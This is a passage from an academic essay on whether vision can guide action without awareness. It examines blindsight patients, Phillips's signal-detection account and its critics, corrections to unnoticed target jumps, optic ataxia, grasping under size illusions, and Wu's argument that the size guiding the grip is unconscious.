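These cases are stronger evidence than D.F.'s in one respect. Patients do not report the object in the blind field at all. If their reports are right, the claim that a person selected X without being aware of X can apply to the object they reach for, not just to one of its features.

These cases are also weaker because the experimenter does part of the selecting. The experimenter usually tells the patient that something is in the blind field and when to reach for it. Before D.B. points, the experimenter has already chosen the light as the target and pointing as the response, so D.B.'s unreported vision only has to supply a position. For S.J., it has to supply a width, which is movement specification, as it was for D.F.

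The psychologist Anthony Marcel wrote in 1986 that thirsty patients do not try to grasp a glass of water in the blind field unless prompted. Many later writers have taken this lack of initiative as a sign that blindsight is unconscious. If Marcel is right, unreported vision can fill in the details of an action that someone else has set up but cannot start one. Phillips finds the example fanciful, since patients like D.B. cannot see form and so could not recognise a glass. He adds that a thirsty person who doubts that a glass is there will not reach for it, whether or not they have some faint experience of it.

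T.N.'s walk is an exception, because nobody pointed out each barrier as he came to it. Phillips calls the walk, on the face of it, a striking example of spontaneous behaviour. But T.N. adjusted his path to get round the barriers on the way to a goal, and did not pick them out as targets.

Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey tested something closer to target selection in an experiment on G.Y. A patch of stripes appeared in either the upper or the lower quarter of his blind field. When asked to name the quarter with the stripes, he was right 64 per cent of the time at high contrast. When asked to name the quarter without them, he still chose the one with the stripes 62 per cent of the time. He did not have this trouble in his sighted field. The stripes drew his answer even when he was asked to avoid them, so the experimenter did not make this selection for him. However, the other quarter was empty,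 so the stripes had no competitor.

The missing experiment would put two objects in the blind field and have the patient reach for the one with a given feature. Experiments on whether cues that G.Y. does not report can direct his attention are also relevant to this gap.

### Blindsight as faint conscious vision

All of this assumes that the patients have no experience of what they act on, which Phillips denies. He hypothesizes that blindsight is conscious vision that has lost most of its usual qualities, and that patients deny having it because they set a high bar for saying that they see. He builds on a 1983 critique by Campion, Latto and Smith, who argued that the early experiments showed no more than poor vision and cautious answers.

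His model comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. Every sensory signal comes with random noise. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far a stimulus shifts the average signal, in standard deviations of the noise. The response criterion is how strong a signal must be before the person says "yes", and it can be high even when d′ is well above zero. A choice between two intervals avoids the criterion because the person only has to pick the one with the stronger signal.

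Paul Azzopardi and Cowey measured G.Y.'s criterion in 1998, on a scale where 0 means no bias and positive values mean reluctance to say yes. It was 1.867 when he had to say whether a disc had appeared, and close to 0 when he chose between two intervals. Suppose that d′ was 1. With normally distributed noise, the standard formulas are:

- Share of correct choices between two intervals: Φ(d′/√2), which is 76 per cent.
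- Share of discs to which he says yes: Φ(d′/2 − c), which is 9 per cent when the criterion c is 1.867.

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. One signal would thus let him choose well and still report seeing almost none of the discs. A conscious signal with a high criterion can produce this pattern, but so could an unconscious one. Phillips therefore looks for predictions on which the two accounts differ.

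The first prediction is that patients will acknowledge experience when researchers change the question. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth tested this with G.Y. in 2001. When they told him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly responded to lights in his blind field, but when they told him to press if he was aware of something, he responded to the same lights across large parts of it. E.Y. had shown the same change years earlier.

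Changing the available answers has a similar effect. Brogaard (2011), in *Are there unconscious perceptual processes?*, describes a study by Morten Overgaard and colleagues of G.R., a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field. When G.R. could say only whether she had seen a figure, she guessed its identity above chance on trials where she said she had not. The researchers then gave her a four-step scale: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". Her accuracy rose and fell with the clarity she reported, as it did in her sighted field.

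S.L., whose lesion researchers have mapped carefully, gave a cleaner result. In 2016, Chiara Mazzi and colleagues found that, on a four-step scale, she rated as "weak experience" some trials she would have called guesses on a two-way scale. On trials she rated "no experience", she did no better than chance.

Phillips's second prediction is that reported awareness and performance should rise and fall together if the criterion stays the same. In a study of seven people with hemianopia, only three could tell which way things moved in the blind field, and only those three reported awareness. G.Y. mostly followed the same pattern when Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche tested him in blocks of 50 trials, but in some blocks he performed well above chance and reported no awareness. Phillips attributes this to a criterion that rose as G.Y. grew tired or tried to meet the experimenters' expectations. This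 is hard to check without independent evidence of when G.Y. was tired.

Phillips argues that patients could have conscious vision in the blind field and still firmly deny it, because little of it is what people would call seeing. Iona Alexander and Cowey found that G.Y. could tell red from blue 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent of the time if he opened his eyes after the colour was already on the screen. He seems to detect sudden changes and edges but not to experience the colour itself. He has described moving things as "a black shadow moving on a black background". A man with ordinary vision on one side could reasonably decline to call this sight. Phillips adds, as further reasons for the denial, that G.Y. has thought of himself as half blind since childhood and that he matters to science because he sees without awareness.

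### The replies to Phillips

Static stimuli pose the hardest problem for Phillips. If G.Y.'s denials came only from a fixed high criterion, he should be equally sensitive whether he says yes or no or chooses between two intervals, after the usual correction for the difference between the tasks. Azzopardi and Cowey found that the two measures agreed for moving stimuli. For static ones, G.Y. was more sensitive when he chose between intervals, and healthy people were not. He seems to have a signal that he can use for guessing but not for detecting.

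Phillips replies, following a later suggestion by Azzopardi and Cowey, that G.Y.'s criterion for static things shifts from trial to trial. A shifting criterion adds noise to yes-or-no answers and makes sensitivity look lower than it is, but it does not affect choices between intervals. G.Y. hardly uses his blind field outside the laboratory, so he has had no chance to settle on a stable criterion for it. Azzopardi and Cowey found signs of a shifting criterion in the way his answers depended on those he had just given. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one man.

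Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips in 2021. They grant that some patients keep some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that in other cases awareness is impaired far more than the ability to discriminate, and that this gap makes blindsight important. They also argue that a shift in criterion may occur within perception rather than in how people choose to answer. The person would not experience a stimulus that fell below such a perceptual criterion.

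Phillips answers both points. On the gap, he says that equal performance does not imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell from its position that a traffic light means stop, while someone with visual form agnosia can tell from its colour, and the two have different experiences. G.Y. could likewise do equally well in both halves of his visual field on the basis of experiences so different that he calls only one of them seeing. On the second point, Phillips doubts that there are separate perceptual criteria. He notes that patients' reports change with the instructions and the answers on offer, which more naturally affect what people say than what they perceive.

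That second answer works for the cases Phillips cites, but it does not cover every case in which a patient reports nothing. The first answer only rebuts an argument against him, by showing that G.Y.'s experience could be different and faint where Michel and Lau think it is absent.

Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, argue that bias cannot explain the findings because choices between two intervals control for the criterion. But Phillips agrees that such choices are unbiased. He thinks the bias is in the patient's statements about awareness, which a forced choice does not measure. Brogaard and Gatzia's better argument is that the awareness researchers find with finer scales is not perceptual, because it lacks the character of seeing a colour or a size. Brogaard had argued earlier that patients instead have a kind of cognitive consciousness, such as a feeling that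 something happened.

Whether that feeling is visual matters less for the question of action. If E.Y. had a conscious impression that something was in a certain place, he was aware of the light in the sense relevant to the argument, even if the impression was nothing like seeing.

Phillips's weakest answer concerns the experiment in which G.Y. had to name the empty quarter. Phillips proposes that G.Y. named the quarter with the stronger signal, as in the ordinary task, and switched only when he clearly saw the stripes. If his criterion for clearly seeing them was high, he would seldom switch. This fits the data, but it would be odd for someone with a faint impression of stripes in one quarter to keep naming that quarter when asked for the empty one.

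### Does the hypothesis cover the hand?

Phillips limits his main argument to deliberate discrimination, in which a patient decides how to answer, and sets aside cases where vision automatically adjusts a movement already under way. The argument covers D.B.'s pointing at a light but may not cover S.J.'s grip or C.B.'s curved reach. In a note near the end, he also suggests that researchers should reconsider whether a single conscious signal controls all action.

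The delay experiments count against that broader suggestion. If S.J. opened her hand to fit a block because she faintly experienced its width, she should have been able to use her memory of that experience after a pause, as healthy people do. Instead, her grip no longer scaled with the block's width, and C.B. no longer avoided obstacles after a two-second delay. Phillips could reply that a very faint experience leaves no memory, but he would then need evidence that this is true of other people whose vision is equally poor.

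A better test would be to have patients like S.J. rate their experience of each block on the four-step scale right after grasping it. S.L.'s choices fell to chance when she reported no experience. If S.J.'s grip still followed the block's width on trials where she reported no experience, faint conscious vision would be a poor explanation of her grasping.

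## Hand corrections to unnoticed target jumps

Evidence from patients is open to doubt because damaged vision may produce unusual reports. In healthy people, experimenters can hide the movement of a target and measure whether the hand still responds to it.

### The double-step task

When people reach for a light that comes on to one side, they usually look at it before their hand has gone far. The eyes get there in one fast jump, called a saccade. People usually don't notice if the target shifts during the saccade by up to about 15 per cent of the distance to it. The double-step task uses this. A target appears (the first step), the person starts to look and reach, and the target moves again as the eyes gather speed (the second step).

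In an early version of the experiment, run by Bruce Bridgeman and colleagues in 1979, people pointed normally to the target's new position without noticing that it had moved, according to *Rise and fall of the two visual systems theory* (Rossetti, Pisella and McIntosh, 2017). In 1986 Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc moved the target when the arm was already moving. Their participants looked and reached towards lights in the dark, and on some trials the light jumped nearer or further away during the saccade. The hand went to the new position even when the person could not see the hand. The reach took no significantly longer than usual, which suggests that people did not stop to plan a second movement. They noticed neither the jump nor the change in their reach. In 1992 Prablanc and Olivier Martin found that the hand also corrects for unnoticed jumps in two dimensions.

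The evidence that these people were unaware of the jump is that they did not report it. Phillips's worry about blindsight, that a person may not mention a faint impression, applies here too. A more serious difficulty is that these participants, unlike blindsight patients, could see the target. Once the saccade ends, the target lies close to where the person is looking. She may see it clearly in its new place, which is all she needs to reach for it, without knowing that it moved. To notice the jump, she would also have to compare the new position with the old one.

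Wu suggests that his argument from size illusions for his Minimal Thesis can be adapted to Prablanc and Martin's results. This would work only if the target still looked as if it were in its old place while the hand headed for the new one. A participant's denial that the target jumped is some evidence of this, but she would deny it just as firmly if she saw the target in its new place and only roughly remembered the old one. An experimenter would have to ask her where the target is now, as well as whether it moved.

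The participants in the 1986 experiment did not feel their arms change course, so the correction did not alert them to the jump. This is surprising because, as Chua and Enns (2005) point out, people are insensitive to their own eye movements but conscious of moving a hand, which they can watch and feel. A 1998 experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod makes it less surprising. People drew straight lines on a tablet with the hand hidden and saw only the trace on a screen, which a computer turned slightly to one side. They kept the trace straight by steering the hand the other way. When asked which way the hand had gone, they mostly described a path close to the line they had seen. So people may misreport a correction even when they can see the reason for it.

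### How far the hand leads

The hand can also respond to a jump before a person reports noticing it. In *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness* (1991), Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod asked people to grasp an object that sometimes moved as the hand set off. They had to correct the reach and say "Tah!" when they became aware of the change. When the object moved, the hand reached its peak acceleration after 107 milliseconds instead of the usual 120, an early sign of the correction. The "Tah!" came 420 milliseconds after the object moved. The timing of each response was the same when people did only that task, so neither task was delaying the other.

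Castiello and his co-authors infer that the brain needs a measurable time to produce a conscious experience, though they acknowledge that this assumes the utterance signals awareness. But saying "Tah!" takes time, so the experience probably came before the sound. The gap of about 300 milliseconds is therefore better read as an upper limit on how long before awareness the hand began to respond, and the experiment does not set a lower limit.

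### Corrections people try not to make

In 2000 Laure Pisella, Yves Rossetti and colleagues compared two responses of the same hand, which avoided the problem of comparing a reach with a spoken word. Participants pointed at a green dot on a touch screen. On one trial in five, the dot jumped left or right as the finger left its starting point. When it jumped, six people had to follow it and another six had to stop the movement at once. Stopping ought to be quicker, since it is the same response whichever way the dot jumps and people can prepare it in advance.

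The people told to stop still landed near the new position on 9 per cent of the trials with a jump. These corrections fell mostly in movements lasting between 200 and 300 milliseconds, whereas careless mistakes would have been spread over fast and slow movements alike. In movements of 200 to 240 milliseconds, the two groups corrected about equally often despite their different instructions. Slower movements left enough time to stop. People who had touched the displaced dot knew they had made a mistake and were frustrated, as if the hand were not responding properly. Pisella's group called the mechanism an "automatic pilot" for the hand.

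Because the participants could see these jumps, the experiment is evidence that people can make corrections without intending to, but not that they can make them without awareness. The speed of the corrections makes it plausible that the same mechanism operated in the 1986 experiment, where people did not notice the jumps.

A second experiment came closer to testing target selection. A green dot and a red dot stood at the two positions used before, and people pointed at the green one. On some trials the dots swapped colours as the finger set off. The people who had to stop made no significant number of corrections. Those who had to follow the green dot did so only slowly, and their movements lasted longer than usual. The hand had the same distance to cover as in the first experiment, but people now had to pick the target by its colour, and the fast corrections disappeared. Pisella's group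 concluded that automatic corrections use only properties such as position and do not require target selection.

### Optic ataxia and patient I.G.

In 1909 the neurologist Rudolf Bálint described a man who recognised objects immediately and could say which of two was closer, but missed them when he reached with his right hand. When he lit a cigarette, he often lit the middle. His left hand made almost no errors. Himmelbach and Karnath (2007) quote this account in *Optic Ataxia*, which takes its title from Bálint's name for the disorder. A comparison of 16 stroke patients who had optic ataxia with 36 who did not linked it to damage near the junction of the parietal and occipital lobes.

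The contrast that Goodale and Milner drew between D.F. and people with optic ataxia appears in several tasks. Some people with optic ataxia turn the hand wrongly when they reach for a slot but can match the orientation of lines. One patient could easily estimate the size of objects, but her grip followed their size only weakly. D.F. loses her grip scaling after a two-second delay, whereas people with optic ataxia reach better if they wait a few seconds. This pair of opposite patterns, called a double dissociation, is further evidence against the idea that D.F. merely has a weak visual signal that is good enough for the easier task, because other patients lose the ability she kept.

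I.G. had a stroke at 29 that damaged the posterior parietal cortex on both sides. When Pisella's group tested her, she could point accurately at a still dot if she was free to move her eyes, and she could always say which way a dot had jumped. In the stopping task she made none of the unwanted corrections that three healthy people made on about 10 per cent of the trials with a jump. In the task that required following the dot, she corrected her reach, but nearly always slowly. She could stop as fast as the healthy people. She said that stopping was easier because changing direction meant first working out where the dot had gone. Healthy people generally said that changing direction took less concentration than stopping.

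A patient with frontal damage did the opposite in a preliminary test. She followed the dot every time it jumped, although throughout the test she could repeat the instruction to stop. The two cases suggest that the posterior parietal cortex produces the fast correction and that the frontal lobes help to suppress it. Pisella's group proposed that such corrections are the dorsal stream's most specific contribution to action. Schenk and McIntosh later made a similar claim, that only fast updating is purely dorsal.

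### Does optic ataxia mirror visual form agnosia?

Rossetti and Pisella, who helped discover the automatic pilot, now criticize the hypothesis it seemed to support. With McIntosh, they argue that optic ataxia and visual form agnosia do not form a double dissociation, because researchers tested the two kinds of patient in different conditions. D.F. grasps well when she looks straight at things, but people with optic ataxia also do well then, and make large errors mainly when reaching for things off to the side. One patient whom Rossetti's group followed became a taxi driver after his stroke. In their 1995 book, Milner and Goodale reproduced a figure of ten patients' reaching errors but left out the results for central vision, where all but one made hardly any errors.

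Most demonstrations that perception survives optic ataxia also come from central vision. Tests in peripheral vision have found perceptual deficits. Tests of D.F. have shown that she also misreaches in peripheral vision, so her visual control of action is not fully intact either.

Further evidence comes from I.G., whose normal stopping in the 2000 experiment had been taken as proof that she saw the jumps as well as anyone. But in *Correlated deficits of perception and action in optic ataxia*, McIntosh, Mulroue and colleagues (2011) point out that she could have stopped when the dot vanished from its old place, without yet registering its new one. They tested her again alongside 11 healthy people. Each participant kept their eyes on a cross at the centre of the screen or to one side, while a dot that began at the centre sometimes jumped left or right. In one task they reached for the dot, and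 in the other they pressed a button to show which way it had jumped.

When the dot jumped while I.G. was looking at a cross on the left, she corrected only 21 or 22 per cent of her reaches, depending on the direction of the jump. When the cross was on the right, she corrected 32 or 35 per cent. The typical healthy participant corrected 95 to 100 per cent. She did badly even when the dot jumped to where she was looking, so her difficulty did not depend only on where the hand had to go. When she looked at the centre, she corrected 65 per cent of her reaches for leftward jumps and 90 per cent for rightward ones, but these corrections were small and often late. She was also slow to report the direction of the jumps, and across the six combinations of gaze and jump, her delays in reporting correlated closely with her failures to correct. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that a delay in shifting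 attention to the side caused both.

This undermines the use of I.G. as someone with normal vision for perception and damaged vision for action. It is weaker evidence about optic ataxia in general, because the correlation comes from one person. In an earlier study of another patient, pointing got much worse the further a target was from where the patient was looking, but detection time did not. *Optic ataxia beyond the dorsal stream cliché* goes further and concludes that the disorder is not a deficit in visually guided movement at all. Bálint's patient is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because a general problem with seeing or attending to the side should affect both hands, but his left hand reached almost perfectly.

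The dispute is about how the brain divides its work. Even if Rossetti and his co-authors are right, healthy people still correct their hand movements without noticing that the target has jumped. Rossetti and his co-authors accept the automatic pilot but reject the idea that it represents vision for action as a whole. They propose that patients with optic ataxia have lost the pilot, and that some blindsight patients can still reach for targets because theirs is spared. They predict that people with blindsight should make fast corrections when a target jumps in the blind field. Such corrections would be a stronger case of action without awareness than those of healthy people, because the patient would deny seeing the target itself.

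### Selection, or a reflex within an action

In the experiments on healthy people, the person has chosen a target, based on a visible light and an instruction, before the hand moves. The correction then adjusts the path to that target. This is movement specification, even when it takes the hand to a different place. The 1986 experiments used a single light, so the correction did not involve picking one item out of several. When the colour of two dots determined the target, people changed course only slowly.

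On Wu's broader use of "select", the person also selects the position that guides her reach, just as she selects the width of a glass when she grasps it. But the 2000 experiment does not support attributing this selection to the person. Wu excludes reflexes because the stimulus leaves open only one response. The people who were supposed to stop had another response available, but their intention to stop had no detectable effect on the fastest corrected movements.

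Unlike a knee jerk, which needs no prior intention, the correction is part of a movement the person has begun towards a goal. In fast pointing, the hand starts to adjust about 100 milliseconds after the target shifts, whether the shift comes just before the reach or halfway through it. The adjustment is much more vigorous for later shifts, when less time remains, so the response depends on how far the reach has progressed. When the person wants to touch the target and does not notice it jump, the correction also helps her do what she intended.

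The hand's correction is best described as a reflex within an action. A person's choice of target determines what her hand follows, and in a fast reach she often cannot stop it from following. An unnoticed jump can therefore change how she carries out the reach, but she could see the target and had already chosen it.

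## Grasping under size illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by large circles looks smaller than it is, and a disc of the same size surrounded by small circles looks larger. When someone picks up one of the discs, researchers can check whether the maximum grip aperture follows the disc's real or apparent size. People under this illusion misreport the size that their grip has to fit, whereas people who miss a target's jump can still see where the target has landed.

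### Choosing a disc and gripping it

Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale were the first to test this, in 1995. *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, by Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, describes the procedure. The experimenters began by measuring how much larger the disc among the large circles had to be for each person to see the two discs as equal. They then showed some pairs that looked equal but were not, and others that were equal but looked different. Half the participants had to pick up the left disc if the two looked the same and the right disc if they looked different, and the other half followed the opposite rule. People chose discs according to how the sizes looked, but their grip mostly fitted the chosen disc's real size.

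Aglioti's group inferred that the dorsal stream computes an accurate size for the hand and that this size is not accessible to awareness. Even on this interpretation, the most favourable to unconscious vision, unconscious processing set only the grip, a detail of the movement. People chose which disc to reach for by its conscious appearance, which they could report.

The illusion still had some effect on grip. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues report in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* that the 14 people in this experiment opened their hands an average of 1.6 millimetres wider for a disc among small circles than for the same disc among large ones.

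### Estimating and grasping in the dark

In 1998 Haffenden and Goodale removed the possibility that people corrected their grip by watching the hand close in on the disc. They also added a task in which people showed the disc's size with finger and thumb, which they treated as a direct expression of what people perceive. Wu sets out the design:

- The participant held down a button that kept the lights on and looked at two displays side by side.
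- In the grasping task, the participant released the button to reach for one of the discs. The lights went out and the participant finished the reach in the dark. The hand reached its maximum opening about 70 per cent of the way to the disc.
- In the estimating task, the participant released the button to show the disc's width with finger and thumb, also in the dark. The participant then picked the disc up, so that both tasks ended with the feel of the real disc.
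- Haffenden and Goodale analysed only the trials on which the person experienced the illusion. On half the trials the person's target was the disc that looked larger, and on the other half it was the disc that looked smaller.

People's width estimates were significantly larger for the disc that looked larger, but their maximum grip aperture did not differ significantly between the two discs.

According to Kopiske and colleagues, the 18 participants opened their hands 1.0 millimetre wider for the disc that looked larger, with a standard error of 0.47 millimetres. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a modest effect of the illusion from none, so it does not show that the grip stayed the same.

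### Comparing like with like

Franz's group and Pavani's group objected that the 1995 experiment had tested seeing and grasping differently. People compare two discs directly to judge whether they look equal, but they need the size of only one disc to pick it up. Direct comparison makes the Ebbinghaus illusion about 50 per cent stronger than the sum of the two displays' separate effects. When both groups showed one display at a time, the illusion changed the grip about as much as it changed judgements of size.

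Haffenden and Goodale's participants estimated only one disc at a time, which avoids this objection, but manual estimates raise a different one. People exaggerate when they show a width with a hand they cannot see. In the 1998 data, estimates grew by about 1.6 millimetres for each extra millimetre of disc size, while grip usually grows by about 0.8. An illusion that makes a disc look larger should therefore increase the estimate about twice as much as the grip, even if both depend on the same perceived size.

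Franz's remedy is to divide each illusion effect by the slope of the response. With numbers invented for illustration:

| Response | Raw illusion effect | Slope | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | 0.8 mm | 0.8 | 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1.0 mm |
| Manual estimate | 1.6 mm | 1.6 | 1.6 ÷ 1.6 = 1.0 mm |

Before correction, the illusion changes the estimate twice as much as the grip, but in both cases its effect matches that of making the disc one millimetre larger. To compare experiments that used different discs, researchers also divide by the disc's size, so one millimetre on a 30-millimetre disc becomes 3.3 per cent. Dividing by the slope is unreliable when the slope is close to zero, because small errors in the slope then greatly change the result. The slopes for grasping and estimating are well above zero, so this is not a problem here.

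Goodale was sceptical of the correction for some years, but his group now uses it. In Franz's analyses, it brought the perceptual measures, which had varied widely between studies, into agreement with one another. The grip effects had never varied much. Across six studies with 146 participants, the illusion changed the grip by between 0.95 and 1.6 millimetres. Researchers had disagreed mainly about whether an effect of that size was significant and what to compare it with.

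### Circles as obstacles

Haffenden and Goodale suggested in 2000 that the displays change the grip because people treat the small circles as obstacles. In the usual display the small circles lie 2 to 5 millimetres from the disc and the large ones roughly 10 to 14 millimetres away. On this account, people can fit their fingers into the wider gap but not the narrower one, so they open the hand around the small circles. The grip would then be wider for the disc that looks larger, but its apparent size would not be the cause.

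They tested this with Schiff in 2001 by moving the small circles out to the distance of the large ones. People's grips were then close to those for the large-circle display, as the obstacle explanation predicts. Franz's group repeated the experiment in 2003 with 52 people instead of 18 and added a display with large circles close to the disc. In their data, people opened their hands less when the circles were large, whatever the gap between the circles and the disc.

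### The four-laboratory experiment

Kopiske and colleagues, including Franz, tried to resolve this contradiction with a registered report. A journal's reviewers approve the question and methods of such a report before data collection begins, so the researchers cannot fit their plan to the results. Laboratories in Parma, Aberdeen, Hamburg and Erlangen each tested 36 right-handed people, 144 in all.

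Participants saw one display at a time, with a disc 28, 30 or 32 millimetres wide. The surrounding circles were small (10 millimetres) or large (54 millimetres) and formed a ring either close to the disc or further out. In the grasping task, participants wore glasses that turned opaque once the hand had moved two centimetres. They also judged each disc's size by choosing the matching circle from a printed series, by showing its width with finger and thumb while they could see their hand, and by doing the same without seeing it.

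With the two traditional displays, people opened their hands to an average of 69.1 millimetres for a disc among small circles and 68.0 for a disc among large ones. Grip opening increased by 0.92 millimetres for each extra millimetre of disc width, so the difference corresponds to about 1.25 millimetres of real width, or 4 per cent of a 30-millimetre disc.

The obstacle explanation failed its clearest test. It predicts a wider grip when large circles are close to the disc than when small circles are further out, but people's grip was slightly and reliably narrower with the large circles (68.0 millimetres) than with the small ones (68.5 millimetres).

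After slope correction, the illusion affected grip about as much as it affected judgements. Only one of nine comparisons between the two was significant, and it was no longer significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The data favoured an equal effect on grip and judgement over no effect on grip by factors ranging from about 8 to more than 1,000. Without the correction, grip differed from the manual estimates, but most of the manual estimates also differed from the choices of a matching circle, although both are supposed to measure perception. This is a good reason to accept the correction.

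A further test depended much less on slopes. Each participant's judgements determined two discs that looked equal, one surrounded by small circles and the other by large circles. On average the discs measured 29.48 and 30.63 millimetres, a difference of 3.9 per cent. The grips should differ by about that much if the hand follows real size, and should be nearly the same if it follows apparent size.

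| Response | Slope | Difference between the two discs, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 0.92 | 1.01% |
| Choosing a matching circle | 1.19 | 1.05% |
| Showing the width, hand in view | 1.41 | 0.48% |
| Showing the width, hand hidden | 1.60 | 0.93% |

The discs did not look exactly equal, and the grip differed between them by about as much as the judgements did. The difference in grip was not close to 3.9 per cent.

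The evidence that grip and judgement depend on the same signal is weaker. If they do, people who experience a stronger illusion should also show a larger effect in their grip. Five of the nine correlations between the two effects were significant, but the largest was only 0.30 and one was slightly negative. Grip measurements are too noisy to produce high correlations, so this result is consistent with a shared signal but does not rule out two signals with a similar bias.

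### One display or two

Whitwell and Goodale replied in a commentary, and *Do visual illusions affect grasping?*, by Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, answered it. Whitwell and Goodale accept that a single display affects the grip as much as it affects perception, and that obstacle avoidance does not explain the effect on the grip. But they argue that only two displays side by side, as in the 1995 and 1998 experiments, can test the two-visual-systems hypothesis, because a single display produces too weak an illusion. They consider the 1998 experiment the best test, and when they recalculated its results with the slope correction, the illusion still affected the estimates far more than the grip.

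Kopiske and colleagues point out that Goodale's group itself used single displays in 2001 and called the results "compelling evidence" that the illusion does not affect the grip. They add that, according to the hypothesis, the hand resists the illusion because the dorsal stream ignores an object's surroundings, and a single ring of circles is also part of an object's surroundings.

Their strongest reply concerns the 1998 data. When participants in that experiment picked pairs of discs that looked equal, the illusion measured about 2.4 millimetres, while the corrected manual estimates gave about 4.7. Picking pairs should have produced the larger figure, because comparing discs directly strengthens the illusion by half. Without that boost, the 2.4 millimetres would fall to about 1.6, a third of the figure from the manual estimates. The two measures of perception therefore differed from each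 other by more than the disc-matching measure differed from the grip.

Whitwell and colleagues have since repeated the two-display experiment at Goodale's university with 24 students, using the 1995 rule for choosing a disc. This time the measures of perception agreed. The discs had to differ by 2.6 millimetres on average to look equal, and the slope-corrected manual estimates showed an illusion of about the same size. The illusion had no reliable effect on grip.

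The experiment mainly tested an explanation based on attention. On this account, the illusion is stronger when people look back and forth between the discs to compare them, and weaker when they look only at their target while reaching. If that is why the grip resists the illusion, people should look back and forth more when they estimate a disc's size than when they grasp it. Eye tracking showed that before moving, people shifted their gaze between the discs less often when they were about to estimate than when they were about to grasp. During the movement, they looked at the target for about the same share of the time in both tasks. This is good evidence against the explanation, although people can also attend to things they are not looking at.

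The lack of any effect on the grip is harder to interpret. It differs from the results of the two-display experiments of 1995 and 1998, which found effects of 1.6 and 1.0 millimetres, and it comes from only 24 grasps per person. The newer experiment also kept the unequal gaps. If a narrow gap makes people open their hands less, it could have cancelled the illusion when the discs were equal. When the discs only looked equal, it would have made the grip narrower for the disc among the small circles. An accurate grip would also have been narrower for that disc, because it really was smaller.

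Whitwell and colleagues reject this explanation because the grip narrowed with the gap in only one of the two conditions, but the explanation predicts that result. However, it also requires two effects to cancel almost exactly, and in the four-laboratory data the near rings did not make people open their hands less. An experiment using two displays with equal gaps would settle the question.

### Illusions that spare the grip

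The Ponzo illusion provides better evidence that grasping resists illusions. In this illusion, two objects lie between converging lines, and the one nearer the point where the lines would meet looks longer. Ganel, Tanzer and Goodale (2008) arranged objects about four centimetres long so that the shorter one looked longer, but people still opened their hands wider for the one that was really longer.

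A difference in slopes cannot explain this, because the grip and the judgement went in opposite directions. The illusion may still have affected the grip, but by less than the real difference in length. Two earlier studies had also found that the Ponzo illusion changed how people lifted an object but not how wide they opened their hands for it. A later study by Whitwell's group did find that a Ponzo display affected the grip. The group attributed this to obstacle avoidance, the explanation that failed for the Ebbinghaus displays.

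Experiments with the Ebbinghaus illusion had generally used discs about three centimetres wide, while most experiments in which an illusion had little or no effect on grip had used larger objects. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) reasoned that people might rely on an object's size when it is small and on the positions of its edges when it is large, because each kind of information is more precise in that range. They tested this with a modified version of the diagonal illusion, in which a line across a large parallelogram looks longer than an equal line across a small one.

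Smeets and colleagues asked 19 people to match the length of a line on a screen to a wooden bar and then to pick the bar up. The bars were 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 5 centimetres long and lay on printed four-sided figures that made them look longer or shorter. The illusion changed the matched lengths by about 10 per cent but had no detectable effect on the grip, for small bars or large ones, so they rejected their own idea. People who experienced a strong illusion with small bars tended to experience a strong one with large bars too, but the strength of a person's illusion did not predict their grip.

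To explain the results, Smeets and colleagues propose that people send finger and thumb to two positions on the object rather than matching the opening of the hand to its size. Smeets and Brenner had found in a pencil-and-paper experiment that the Ebbinghaus illusion changes where points on the object's edge appear to be, whereas the modified diagonal illusion changes apparent length but not apparent positions. If the fingers go to where the edges appear to be, the Ebbinghaus illusion should affect the grip and the diagonal illusion should not. This accounts for both findings without a second, hidden representation of size.

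However, the diagonal illusion did affect the grip in an experiment in which people lost all sight of the display as the hand set off. Smeets and colleagues, whose participants could see the bar throughout, suggest that position information fades quickly in the dark, so people rely on size instead. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, also affects the grip, even for objects longer than three centimetres.

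### Wu's argument from the two sizes

Suppose that the grip really does resist the Ebbinghaus illusion. It still takes an argument to show that the size guiding the hand is unconscious, since the person might consciously see the disc as having both sizes. Wu offered such an argument for the Minimal Thesis in 2013, using Haffenden and Goodale's results. He assumes something false in order to derive a contradiction from it, a form of argument called a reductio. It concerns the moment, *t*, when the person starts to reach and is experiencing the illusion:

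1. At *t*, the visual representation that controls the reach represents the disc as having size *x*.
2. At *t*, the conscious visual representation that controls the report represents the disc as having a different size, *y*.
3. Suppose that the representation in step 1 is conscious.
4. Then at *t* the person has one conscious visual representation of the disc as *x* and another of it as *y*.
5. So the person has a conscious visual representation of the disc as both *x* and *y*.
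6. If someone visually and consciously represents a thing as F and G, it looks F and G to her.
7. So the disc looks to her to have both sizes.
8. It does not look that way.
9. So the representation that guides the reach is not conscious.

Wu bases step 1 on the finding that the grip did not differ significantly between the two discs. The size *x* need not be accurate, as long as it stays the same. For step 2, he reasons that if people had consciously seen the disc as *x* on every trial, their estimates would have stayed the same too, but the estimates changed. Step 5 depends on the view, held by many philosophers, that a normal person's conscious experiences at one time form a single experience.

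One might object to step 8 that people experience both sizes but fail to notice one. Wu answers that, if so, they should be able to notice it by attending in the right way. When marks added to a Müller-Lyer figure show that its two segments are equal, some people may be able to see the segments as both equal and unequal. The Ebbinghaus display has no such marks, and people who attend to it carefully do not see the disc as having two sizes.

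According to Wu, Mole objected that people grasped and estimated at different times, so the data do not show that anyone had both representations at once. Wu replies that the displays, the viewing conditions and the darkness during the movement were the same in both tasks, and that people were probably attending to the disc's size in both. The gaze study complicates this reply because people looked around the display differently before grasping and before estimating. But they shifted between the discs more before grasping, which should have strengthened the illusion, so the difference does not help Mole. Wu suggests that Haffenden and Goodale could have answered the objection by measuring the estimate and the grip in the same task.

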